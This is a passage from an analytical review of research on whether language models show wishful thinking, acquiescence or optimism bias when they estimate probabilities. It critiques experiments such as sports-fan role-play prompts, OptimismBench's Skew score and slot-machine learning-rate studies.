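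Braun's counts support the fall in agreement, but not a general preference for the word "no". "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" form a complementary pair, and a consistent model says yes to exactly one of them. There were 3,394 English texts, so the yes answers to the two questions should total 3,394:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Total as a share of texts |
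|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 98% |

The value of *a* is half the amount by which the total exceeds 100%, expressed here in percentage points of yes answers. It is between 10 and 15 for four of the models, which lean towards "yes" on this measure, and about −1 for GPT-4o. In Polish the total is above 100% for all five models, and in German it ranges from 85% to 134%.

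Braun reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second label. That works for "Do you agree?", but a model that answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid is choosing the first label. Gemma answered "no" to the disagreement question 1,605 times, many more than the 409 times it had chosen the second label but far fewer than the 2,985 times it had chosen the first.

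The fall in agreement remains to be explained. When models chose between two labels, the label that later became "yes" always came first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated its share. A question such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" may also just confuse a model, in which case the totals above overstate any preference for "yes". Braun used only one version of each prompt, so the data can't settle either point. But they show that rewording a question can change a quarter of a model's answers even when nobody has a stake in them. Desirability experiments look for shifts of a few points, which a careless change of wording could easily hide.

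### Pairs that do not sum to 100

Paleka and colleagues asked models for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, then checked whether the two added up to 100%. They used 200 pairs of questions from forecasting sites and 300 from news articles, and counted a pair as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as forecasts of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

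That apparent strong acquiescence may not be real, because o1-mini did about as badly when the second question paraphrased the first instead of negating it, failing 56% and 53%. Random variation could produce both results. If a model's answers vary around perfectly coherent estimates with a standard deviation of 10 points, the sum of two answers will miss 100 by more than 10 points almost half the time. The score also ignores the direction of the error, so totals of 110 and 90 can look the same. Coherence doesn't guarantee knowledge either, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes.

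Random variation explains less of the inconsistency in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), which averaged five answers for each statement. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write uncertain claims and their negations, checked them by hand, and asked seven models for their confidence in each. On average across the models, the two confidences added up to more than 10 points above or below 100 in 72% of pairs. The share was 94% for the small model Llama 3 8B and 53% for GPT-4o mini. It was 59% for GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 pairs instead of 400. Telling models to think step by step made no real difference.

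Averaging five answers reduces a standard deviation of 10 points to about 4.5, which would leave only about 11% of pairs more than 10 points off. Some of the error therefore probably persisted across answers, but Freedman and Toni also report only the size of the errors, not their direction. The persistent part could even be the opposite of acquiescence, because their prompt asked how confident the model was that a statement was "correct, accurate, and truthful", and a cautious model might give low probabilities to both a claim and its negation.

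The direction is visible in Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, though its cause is not. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as whether a random day in England would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these is

*P*(A) + *P*(B and not A) − *P*(A or B)

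which is zero because "A or B" covers exactly two cases: A happens, or B happens without it. The models' errors followed a pattern familiar from people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms come out near zero, sums with one extra added term come out positive, and sums with two extra terms are about twice as far out.

Acquiescence would produce this pattern. If every answer is *a* points too high, one extra term leaves an error of *a* and two leave 2*a*. Zhu and Griffiths propose something else, a pull towards 50%. In their account, a judge draws a sample of *N* imagined cases and combines it with a prior assumption centred on 50%, whose strength is *β*. The average answer, in percent, is then

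(*N* × *P* + 100*β*) / (*N* + 2*β*)

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, this is 0.8*P* + 10. An estimate of 20% becomes 26%, and one of 80% becomes 74%. Each extra term in a sum adds 10 points of error.

Asking for the probability of A and, separately, of "not A" would distinguish the two explanations. If estimates are pulled towards 50%, the two answers still sum to 100%, as 26% and 74% do, whereas a habit of agreeing would push the total above 100%. But Zhu and Griffiths asked about "not A" only in combination with B, so their results fit either explanation.

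The pull towards 50% can hide part of a desirability effect. Suppose that wanting the product to sell raises the underlying estimate from 40% to 48%, and wanting it to flop lowers it to 32%. After the pull, the answers are 48.4% and 35.6%, so half the gap between them is 6.4 points instead of 8. Complementary pairs sum to 100 with or without the pull, so the researcher can't detect it from those sums.

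Newer models are far more coherent, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on short sets of records such as an inspection log for a faulty pump. Each model gave probabilities for sets of alternatives that covered every possibility, and its median total was within 2 points of 100. Judging evidence in a prompt is easier than forecasting an open question, so the same models might not be as coherent about next year's election.

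Potash also set a harder test. In one item, the model forecasts whether a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from three news sources. In separate conversations, it gives the chance that one source is careful, the chance of closure if it is, and the chance of closure if it isn't. Weighting the last two answers by the first should reproduce the model's direct forecast. The average discrepancy was 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Opus 5.5, and considerably larger for several other models.

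To test whether a discrepancy was noise, Potash asked some items in three wordings. The model is unstable if the discrepancy changes between wordings but averages near zero, whereas its judgments really conflict if the discrepancy stays on one side of zero. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. After a correction for noise, the typical persistent discrepancy was 0.11 for GLM, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini.

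These persistent errors mostly differed from item to item rather than going in one direction. If acquiescence behaves similarly, a single *a* for each model will be misleading. A model that adds 10 points on one question and subtracts 10 on the next has an average *a* of zero, but neither of its pairs is coherent. A researcher correcting for acquiescence therefore needs to ask the negation of each question she uses, rather than apply a correction estimated from other questions.

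### How the choice of questions can imitate optimism

If a researcher skipped the experiment and instead checked against resolved questions whether a model's forecasts of good news are too high, the result would depend on which questions she picked.

Suppose a model has *a* = 5, so it overstates the probability of "yes" by 5 points, but it has no desirability effect and its forecasts are otherwise perfect. A researcher gives it 100 questions. "Yes" would be good news on 80 of them, such as "Will the drug win approval?", and bad news on 20, such as "Will the bank fail?". The model overstates the probability of the good outcome by 5 points on the 80 questions and understates it by 5 points on the other 20. Its average error is (80 × 5 − 20 × 5) / 100 = 3 points in favour of the good outcome, so it looks optimistic. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would look equally pessimistic.

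The share of questions that resolve "yes" can have a similar effect. Suppose "yes" is always good news and a model with no acquiescence gives answers that follow 0.8*P* + 10. If every event has a 20% chance, the model answers 26% and looks 6 points too optimistic, but if every event has an 80% chance, it answers 74% and looks 6 points too pessimistic. An uninformed model that always answers 50% would be off by 30 points in each case.

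Question sets can easily contain too many questions that resolve "yes". Paleka and colleagues note that questions written from a news article would typically do so, since the article reports something that happened. To correct this, they had a model replace key names in some questions while keeping the theme. The tournament questions that Schoenegger and colleagues used were fairly balanced between "yes" and "no", but their topics ranged from conflict in the Middle East to literary prizes and air quality. No one can tell whether forecasts that were too high were also too hopeful without sorting the questions by whether "yes" was good news.

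Asking each question both ways and averaging the answers removes the effect of acquiescence. The founder's adviser gives a 53% chance of meeting the target and a 57% chance of missing it, which implies a 43% chance of meeting it. The average of 53 and 43 is 48, or *P* + *v*. For the rival's adviser, the average of 37 and 27 is 32, or *P* − *v*. Averaging doesn't remove the pull towards 50%, which affects both wordings alike, so we still need to compare the two advisers.

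Using all four versions need not require more conversations than using two. Splitting 400 conversations equally among the four versions gives as precise an estimate of *v* as holding 200 with each adviser in a single wording, and it also gives an estimate of *a*.

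## Do models show wishful thinking in tests built for people?

Models mostly don't show wishful thinking in these tests, although most of the evidence comes from models of early 2025. Yongsatianchot and Marsella ran the most direct test, adapting psychologists' tasks for people. Most of their prompts produced no shift in the probability estimates. A few produced much larger shifts than the human experiments did, but only when the researchers had told the model to answer as a particular character.

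### Sports fans and game-show contestants

One prompt in the first experiment puts the model in a sports bar before an American football match between the Orlando Sharks and the Miami Dolphins. A television analyst says the Sharks have a 50% chance of winning, based on 100 simulation trials. The model then gives its own probability that the Sharks will win. It plays a die-hard Sharks fan at a championship final in the version where a Sharks win is most desirable, and a die-hard Dolphins fan at the same final in the version where it is least desirable. Two versions with casual supporters and one with a neutral observer fall between these.

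The other three scenarios follow the same plan. In one, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn and may win or lose up to $10,000 if it is blue. Another concerns a hurricane approaching Florida. The last is a match of quidditch, the fictional sport from the Harry Potter books, which the researchers chose because training data should contain far less about it than about football.

Yongsatianchot and Marsella also varied the stated probability (25%, 50% or 75%), the number of simulation trials behind it (100 or 10,000) and the role. Some prompts gave the model no role, some told it to imagine being in the situation, and some told it to answer from the perspective of "Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida". The combinations made 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 360 versions. They ran each version ten times on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

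With a stated chance of 50%, two combinations of model and scenario showed clear wishful thinking in both directions, both of them when the model played Taylor:

| Model and sport | Taylor supports the team | Taylor supports its opponent | Desirability effect (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, football | 66.5% | 40.0% | 13 points |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 62.5% | 33.0% | 15 points |

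When Taylor supported neither team, or when the prompt gave no role, both models stayed at 50%. In a few other cases, models raised a team's chances when Taylor supported it but did not lower them when Taylor supported the other side. Sonnet, for example, gave Taylor's quidditch team a 60.5% chance. DeepSeek and Gemini did something similar for football. No model showed a clear pattern for the urn or the hurricane.

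DeepSeek's quidditch answers at the other stated probabilities reveal more about the form of the effect. The factors in this table compare the odds in each answer with the odds that the commentator gave:

| Stated chance | Taylor supports the team | Factor | Taylor supports its opponent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.0% | × 2.0 | 16.5% | ÷ 1.7 |
| 50% | 62.5% | × 1.7 | 33.0% | ÷ 2.0 |
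| 75% | 82.5% | × 1.6 | 26.0% | ÷ 8.5 |

Five of the six answers are consistent with a wish multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.6 to 2, roughly as Mayraz's theory of human wishful thinking predicts. In the sixth, however, an opposing fan who has just heard that a team has a 75% chance gives it 26%. That is very close to the 25% chance of the fan's own team, so the model may have answered about the wrong team.

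### Could the exceptions be flukes?

The experiment tested 192 combinations of model, scenario, stated probability, number of trials and type of role-play, not counting the prompts with no role. At the researchers' 1% significance level, chance alone would produce a significant rise in the forecast for the desired outcome in about one of them, so some of the one-sided cases could be accidents. Chance is far less likely to raise one forecast and lower its counterpart in the same combination, and the two clear effects are also many times larger than the random variation between runs.

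A bigger problem is that the ten runs repeat one prompt, so they amount to a single test. DeepSeek's average of 40.0% in the table above has a confidence interval of zero width because the model gave the same answer every time. This shows that the prompt reliably produces that number, but a researcher would need to try many matches and many descriptions of fans to learn whether DeepSeek is biased about sport. The two researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically try other wordings.

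The tests could also have missed small effects. The confidence intervals for Sonnet's football answers imply that single runs varied by about 4 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of just over 1 point. A wish that moved forecasts by 2 points, roughly what Windschitl and Qiao found when people gave probabilities for games of chance, would usually not have reached the 1% significance threshold.

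The design also makes some null results less informative than they look. In the hurricane scenario, the "desirable" version describes someone who has already paid to evacuate. If the storm hits, she can feel that the money was well spent, but her house may still be damaged. It is doubtful that she wants the storm to come, so finding no effect there is only weak evidence against wishful thinking.

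The number of simulation trials made no difference to the answers. Yongsatianchot and Marsella had expected less wishful thinking with 10,000 trials than with 100. The larger number cuts the standard error of an estimated 50% from 5 percentage points to half a point, but the match stays almost as uncertain, because even a fan who knows that the chance is exactly 50% can't tell who will win.

### Bias or acting?

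Comparing the two types of role-play gives the best evidence about what caused the exceptions. Both prompts describe a die-hard Sharks fan and include the same match, analyst and 50% figure, but one uses the wording "imagine you are in the following situation" and the other introduces a character named Taylor. If wanting the Sharks to win had distorted the model's estimate, both prompts should have produced a shift. The clear shifts appeared only with Taylor, where the prompt also instructed the model to answer from the character's perspective. A model that follows this instruction well might answer 66% because a die-hard fan would, while its own estimate stays at 50%.

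The second experiment supports this reading. It used only the urn, with a stated chance of 50%, because the models had tended to treat that scenario as a calculation. Yongsatianchot and Marsella added six models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then tried progressively stronger prompts. Making the model play Taylor did not produce wishful thinking, and neither did adding that it should consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it. Adding that Taylor felt "really hopeful about the outcome" did, in three of the ten models:

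| Model | Blue ball wins $10,000 | Blue ball loses $10,000 | Desirability effect (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 38.5% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning version | 52.5% | 45.0% | 4 points |

The prompt's wording strongly encouraged these answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Opus 3 gave probabilities above 50% even in a practice round with no money involved, and the researchers found remarks about feeling optimistic in the replies. These models seem to have treated "hopeful" as a reason to give a higher probability to whichever outcome the question named.

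Money still affected the answers in the hopeful condition, where all three models in the table gave probabilities below 50% when a blue ball would cost Taylor $10,000. But a model that was only portraying Taylor well would do the same. To find out whether the model's own estimate had changed, the researchers could have ended each conversation by asking it to step out of the role and give its own probability, or to choose a bet on Taylor's behalf that depended on the true odds.

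Seven of the ten models, including DeepSeek V3, did not show the full pattern even with every encouragement. Yet DeepSeek V3 had shifted its quidditch forecasts by 15 points without any mention of hope. A general tendency to expect what one wants should not depend so heavily on whether the event is a match or a draw from an urn.

### Are people different?

In Irwin's experiment, students were more likely to predict a marked card when it would win them a point. Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast this with the models' neutrality about the urn, but the models had to give a probability rather than predict an outcome. When Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments in which people gave probabilities or confidence ratings for games of chance, the average effect of desirability was almost exactly zero, so people and models look much the same when asked for probabilities.

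Models and people differ in sport, where the models that shifted look more biased. In the dart contests in Krizan and Windschitl's review, team members rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents did. The corresponding gap is 26.5 points for Sonnet's football fans and almost 30 for DeepSeek's quidditch fans. The comparison isn't exact, because a die-hard fan at a final cares more than someone throwing darts in an experiment. Still, a natural explanation for such a large gap is that the models are caricaturing fans, particularly as most of the other combinations showed no effect.

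The printed probability limits what either comparison can establish, because a contestant or a model told "50%" can simply repeat it. Mayraz's farmers and bakers had to judge a price chart for themselves, and their roles did affect their forecasts. For wishful thinking about chance, Yongsatianchot and Marsella also cite a 1992 paper by Cohen and Wallsten, which expressed the probabilities in words. A model told that a blue ball is "fairly likely" would have to interpret the phrase, and its answers for the winning and losing contestants could then differ. Yongsatianchot and Marsella suggest testing this next.

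### The model's own prospects

Whereas the experiments with Taylor use outcomes that are desirable for an invented person, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tried to use outcomes that are desirable for the model itself. Their optimism test describes a good or bad situation and asks the model how likely an abstract subject is to face it. In a separate conversation, the model answers the same question about itself. A model counts as optimistic if it considers itself more likely than the other subject to face a good situation or less likely to face a bad one.

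The test covers 200 management scenarios in five variations each. For a good situation, the score is the model's probability for itself minus its probability for the other subject, divided by the larger of the two. For a bad situation, the sign is reversed. Answers of 70% for itself and 60% for the other person therefore give 10/70, or 0.14. The possible scores run from −1 to 1, and the averages for the twenty models, all from 2024 or earlier, were small:

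| Average optimism score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | GPT-4o |
| 0.11 | Gemma 2 27B |
| 0.09 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 0.08 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 0.07 | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Large, Yi-Large |
| 0.06 | Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 72B |
| 0.05 | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| 0.04 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Phi-3.5 |
| 0.03 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM-2 7B |
| 0.02 | Llama 3.1 70B |
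| 0.00 | Llama 3.2 3B |

The researchers also scored a program that picked answers at random. Its score should average zero but came out at 0.04, and nine of the twenty models scored no higher. Random answers vary more than a real model's do, so 0.04 isn't a strict threshold for noise, but it does give reason to doubt scores of 0.05 or 0.06.

GPT-4o's 0.14 is harder to dismiss, but the score can't be converted to percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.14, while a rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, so a few rare events can dominate the average. The model may also be right to give different answers for a program and a person. The test measures something like unrealistic optimism. It doesn't compare the model's estimates for the same event when that event is good for the model and when it is bad.

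Another test in the same collection bears more directly on wishful thinking. The prompt tells the model that an organisation has hired it to run a business activity that typically succeeds half the time, then asks the model to estimate its own chance of success. Nineteen of the twenty models leaned towards success. Their average score was 0.14, against −0.01 for random answers. But most of the prompts also say something like that the model knows the activity well or has full freedom in how to run it, and a manager with those advantages could reasonably expect to beat the average. Adding a version in which the manager profits if the activity fails would separate the wish to succeed from confidence in the ability to succeed.

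### Good and bad surprises at the slot machine

The other line of work inherited from psychology looks at how an agent learns from wins and losses. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines in a text game. The prompt listed the results of past plays, and the model chose which of two machines to play next. It never stated a probability. The researchers inferred its expectations from its choices, using a standard model of learning:

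*V*(new) = *V*(old) + *α* × (*r* − *V*(old))

Here *V* is what the player expects a machine to pay, *r* is what it has just paid, and the learning rate *α* is the fraction of the surprise, *r* − *V*, that the player adds to *V*. To look for optimism, the researchers fitted one *α* for good surprises and another for bad ones. In the first task, the best-fitting values were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Suppose the player expects 25 cents from a machine that pays either 50 cents or nothing. A win raises the expectation to about 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents.

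The results of two variations are hard to explain as simple optimism. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, bad surprises about that machine counted for more than good ones. The model seemed to learn most from evidence that it had chosen well. When the prompt reported that "someone else" had played a machine, a single learning rate for good and bad surprises fitted best. Earlier studies had found the same three patterns in people, though people favoured good surprises less strongly in the basic task.

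Schubert and colleagues warn that their conclusion rests on fitted learning rates and that some other process might produce the same choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, gives a concrete reason for concern. A learner that starts with no information about a machine and updates exactly as probability theory requires estimates the chance of a win as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2) after *s* wins and *f* losses. Its estimate starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 after a win or 1/3 after a loss, so its learning rate is 1/3 after either outcome. After ten plays, the rate has fallen to 1/13, but it is still the same for wins and losses.

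Godara fitted the model with two fixed learning rates to the choices of an unbiased learner whose learning rate falls over time. The fit showed optimism about the chosen machine and the reverse pattern for the other one. This happens because the learner switches machines less and less as its learning rate falls. The fitted model's rates are fixed, so it can reproduce so little switching only by giving less weight to outcomes that favour a switch.

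The method can find a bias that isn't there when a learner approaches the best possible strategy, which affects how to read another of Schubert and colleagues' results. They trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on these tasks, found the same uneven learning rates, and concluded that uneven learning may be rational.

A simple habit of repeating choices could have a similar effect, and this habit is strong in newer models. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 two options that each paid off 25% of the time. People in an earlier study had divided their choices about evenly. The models almost always started with the first option listed, and at the least random settings they stuck to one option for at least 80% of the game in at least 90% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched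 after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

Wang and colleagues fitted one learning rate for all surprises, so they did not repeat the test for optimism. Fitting separate rates for good and bad surprises to players that ignore 97% of their losses would probably show very little learning from bad news. A habit of repeating their own choices would also explain the "someone else" result, because it doesn't apply to choices that another player made. For now, the slot-machine experiments are weak evidence that models update more on good news than on bad.

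### What later models add

No one appears to have repeated Yongsatianchot and Marsella's experiments on models released in 2026. Newer studies of related questions don't suggest a human kind of wishful thinking. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat four political experiments in which people's goals had affected their reasoning. The models did not behave as people would be expected to, though they resembled each other in some ways, including when they declined to answer. These experiments concern opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

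In medicine, models leaned toward pessimism. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared how far models revised a patient's risk after signs of worsening and after equally strong signs of improvement. They revised it more after signs of worsening. This could be because a 20% risk can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so the researchers divided each revision by the room available. The imbalance remained at every level of initial risk. A model trained to be careful about health might behave this way even if the desirability of recovery has no effect on its estimates. Sharot reported the reverse in people, who learned more from good news, but they were judging their own risks, while the models were judging other people's.

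Other parts of the human research have not been repeated with models. Yongsatianchot and Marsella asked only for probabilities, so nobody knows whether the same models would name their favourite more often if asked simply who will win. In people, that change of question makes the largest difference. There also seems to be no published experiment that randomly gave a model the role of farmer or baker and had it forecast from the same ambiguous chart.

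## Do models lean towards good outcomes when nobody has a stake?

Models may lean towards good outcomes when nobody has a stake. The largest study of this question can't settle it, because its score doesn't measure which outcome a model favours. Studies that compare models' answers with known numbers are more informative. They suggest that models lean towards the good side when they guess, and that models too often predict that share prices will rise, though the share-price finding has several explanations that don't involve desirability.

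### Sixty scenarios, asked both ways

Cho and Koshiyama published their benchmark, OptimismBench, in July 2026. It contains 60 short scenarios, ten each about academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics feel less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, in a separate conversation, the chance that the student doesn't. No scenario includes a base rate, and reasonable estimates should fall between 20% and 80%.

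The researchers call their score *Skew*:

Skew = *P*(success) − (100 − *P*(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. A model that gives a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing has implied a 60% chance of passing, so its Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They put each question to 16 models from eight developers, five or ten times per model, and averaged the results:

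| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

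All 16 scores differ significantly from zero. The scores exclude answers of exactly 50%, which the researchers treat as refusals, but including them changes no score by more than 1.3 points.

Each model's score is stable. When the researchers translated the scenarios, Sonnet's Skew stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in six languages. Across 17 models, scores typically varied by 7.2 points between models in the same language, but by only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. In the models they checked, changing the temperature (the randomness of the model's answers), the system prompt or the person in the scenario didn't reverse the score's sign, and neither did a warning about optimism bias.

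Fifteen control questions included a base rate or could be solved with simple arithmetic. In one, a graduate programme accepts 25% of its applicants. The models repeated the given figures, and the average offset was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to work out a probability for itself. The control shows that the models can give complementary answers, but a model that copies a number from the prompt has little opportunity to show bias.

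The researchers compared eleven base models with their chat versions to see how post-training affects the score. The chat version scored lower in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and higher in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It scored 53.5 points higher in the one Gemma pair and 2.8 points lower in the one Mistral pair. Some of these comparisons are shaky because the base models often failed to answer in the required format. The Mistral base model gave usable answers only 11% of the time, and the two largest Llama base models did so about 60% of the time.

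### What Skew measures

In the additive model, Skew measures acquiescence, not desirability. It is therefore zero for both a coherent optimist, who gives a 70% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing, and a coherent pessimist, who gives 30% and 70%.

The score's sign can even be the opposite of what its name suggests. In the startup example from the paper's abstract, a model gives success a 70% chance and failure a 15% chance. Its Skew is 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which counts as pessimistic, even though the model rates success as more than four times as likely as failure.

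Cho and Koshiyama could avoid this problem by reversing one of the answers before applying the formula, but a worked example in their appendix shows that they don't. In it, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. They calculate a Skew of −8 and call the pair pessimistic.

The appendix also gives the average answers of six models to each kind of question, from a run with five answers per question. Averaging the chances of success that the two answers imply gives a balanced estimate, free of acquiescence:

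| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Balanced chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

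GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew here because it rates both success and failure as more likely than not. Cho and Koshiyama attribute its score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". Gemini Pro counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, even though Gemini Pro's balanced estimate of success is one point lower. The six Skews span 21 points, while the balanced estimates span only 5.

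The balanced estimates can't show that any of these models is biased, because the scenarios are invented and have no right answer. Cho and Koshiyama measure each answer against 50%, and so they say that Sonnet underestimates good outcomes but is nearly accurate about bad ones. If 45% of such students, shops and projects succeeded, Sonnet's estimates would be less than 2 points too low for success and about 6 points too low for failure, which would reverse their conclusion.

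The wording of the questions can also make a model appear to lean towards good outcomes. The question about the bad outcome often adds "not" to the question about the good one, as in "passes" and "does not pass". If a model gives lower probabilities to sentences containing "not", its balanced estimate of success will rise even if it has no preference for good outcomes. Adding scenarios in which the good outcome is that something doesn't happen, such as an infection not returning, would separate these two explanations.

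### Tests that the score cannot fail

Cho and Koshiyama also checked whether the bias came from sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. They compared their default scenarios, which are about "a person", with versions about "you" and about a close friend who asks for advice. Changing whom the scenario was about had an effect of less than 2 points in the two models they tested, so they rule out sycophancy.

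But a shift towards the outcome the user wants would raise one answer and lower the other, leaving Skew unchanged. Averaging all the answers would hide the shift in the same way. The researchers would have to compare the answers about success alone, or the balanced estimates, across the three versions. Even then, any difference might come from who the question is about rather than which outcome is wanted, since "you" could refer to the model, and models don't sit exams.

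Another test added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to each scenario, such as one about whether a founder has industry experience. GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher with the encouraging sentence than with the discouraging one, and Sonnet's were 25.8 points higher. GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias is robust, but an encouraging sentence should raise the chance of success and lower the chance of failure by the same amount, so there is no reason to expect it to change Skew.

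The system prompt may also have weakened any effect of desirability. It told the models that they were outside observers and should estimate each probability regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad. People who ask a chatbot about their exam don't usually include that instruction.

OptimismBench is still useful for measuring how consistently models answer opposite questions. GPT-5.4-mini gives a 57% chance of success on average when asked for it directly, but its answers imply a 44% chance when it is asked for the chance of failure. On the additive model, acquiescence ranges from about −4 points for Sonnet to 8 points for GLM-4.7-flash. The base-chat comparisons show that post-training can change this inconsistency in either direction, but not that it makes a model more or less hopeful.

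### Recommendations, opportunities and risks

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other kinds of question. For the recommendation questions, a model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, such as approving a bike-lane proposal, and separately how strongly it would recommend the alternative, such as studying the proposal further. For the salience questions, it rated how significant the opportunities in a scenario were and, separately, how significant the risks were. Four of the models show the pattern:

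| Model | Skew for salience | Skew for recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +42.3 | −60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36.6 | −69.6 |
| Mistral Large | +35.3 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +21.1 | −37.4 |

Skew was positive for probabilities and salience in all seven models, but negative for recommendations in six. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the models are cautious about recommending action but rate opportunities as more significant than risks.

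Neither conclusion follows from these scores, because the two ratings don't have to sum to 100 as the probabilities of opposite outcomes do. Llama's −69.6 means its ratings for acting and for the alternative averaged about 15 out of 100, so it didn't strongly recommend either. Qwen's +42.3 means its ratings for opportunities and risks averaged 71. Both ratings should be high for a venture that could make or lose a fortune. We would need the two ratings separately to find out whether models give more weight to opportunities than to risks.

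It is also unclear how the salience task worked. Elsewhere in the appendix, the model lists three important factors and labels each as positive, negative or neutral, which wouldn't produce ratings from 0 to 100. The pilot does show that a model's Skew on probability questions poorly predicts its Skew on other questions.

### The first number that comes to mind

*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for each of 40 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.4 hours, an ideal of 1.9 and a first number of 3.3. The researchers count this as a pull towards the ideal because the first number is on the same side of the average as the ideal.

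This pull appeared for 24 of the 36 quantities that produced consistent answers, more than would be expected by chance. But GPT-4's first number hardly depended on the question. It was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 quantities, including 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day, 3.2 for hours of sleep and 3.4 for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam.

Most of the quantities were things like lies, minutes late and cigarette smokers, where less is better and GPT-4's average was well above 3, so almost any small number is on the ideal side of the average. A program that always answered 3 would be on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 quantities, compared with 24 for GPT-4. In an earlier version of the test, people's answers did depend on the question. They thought that 33% of students cheated on exams on average and that about 2% would be ideal, and their first number averaged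 19.5%.

Sivaprasad and colleagues ran a better test with an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. Another described it as unhealthy and gave better grades to people who did less. A third gave only the hours.

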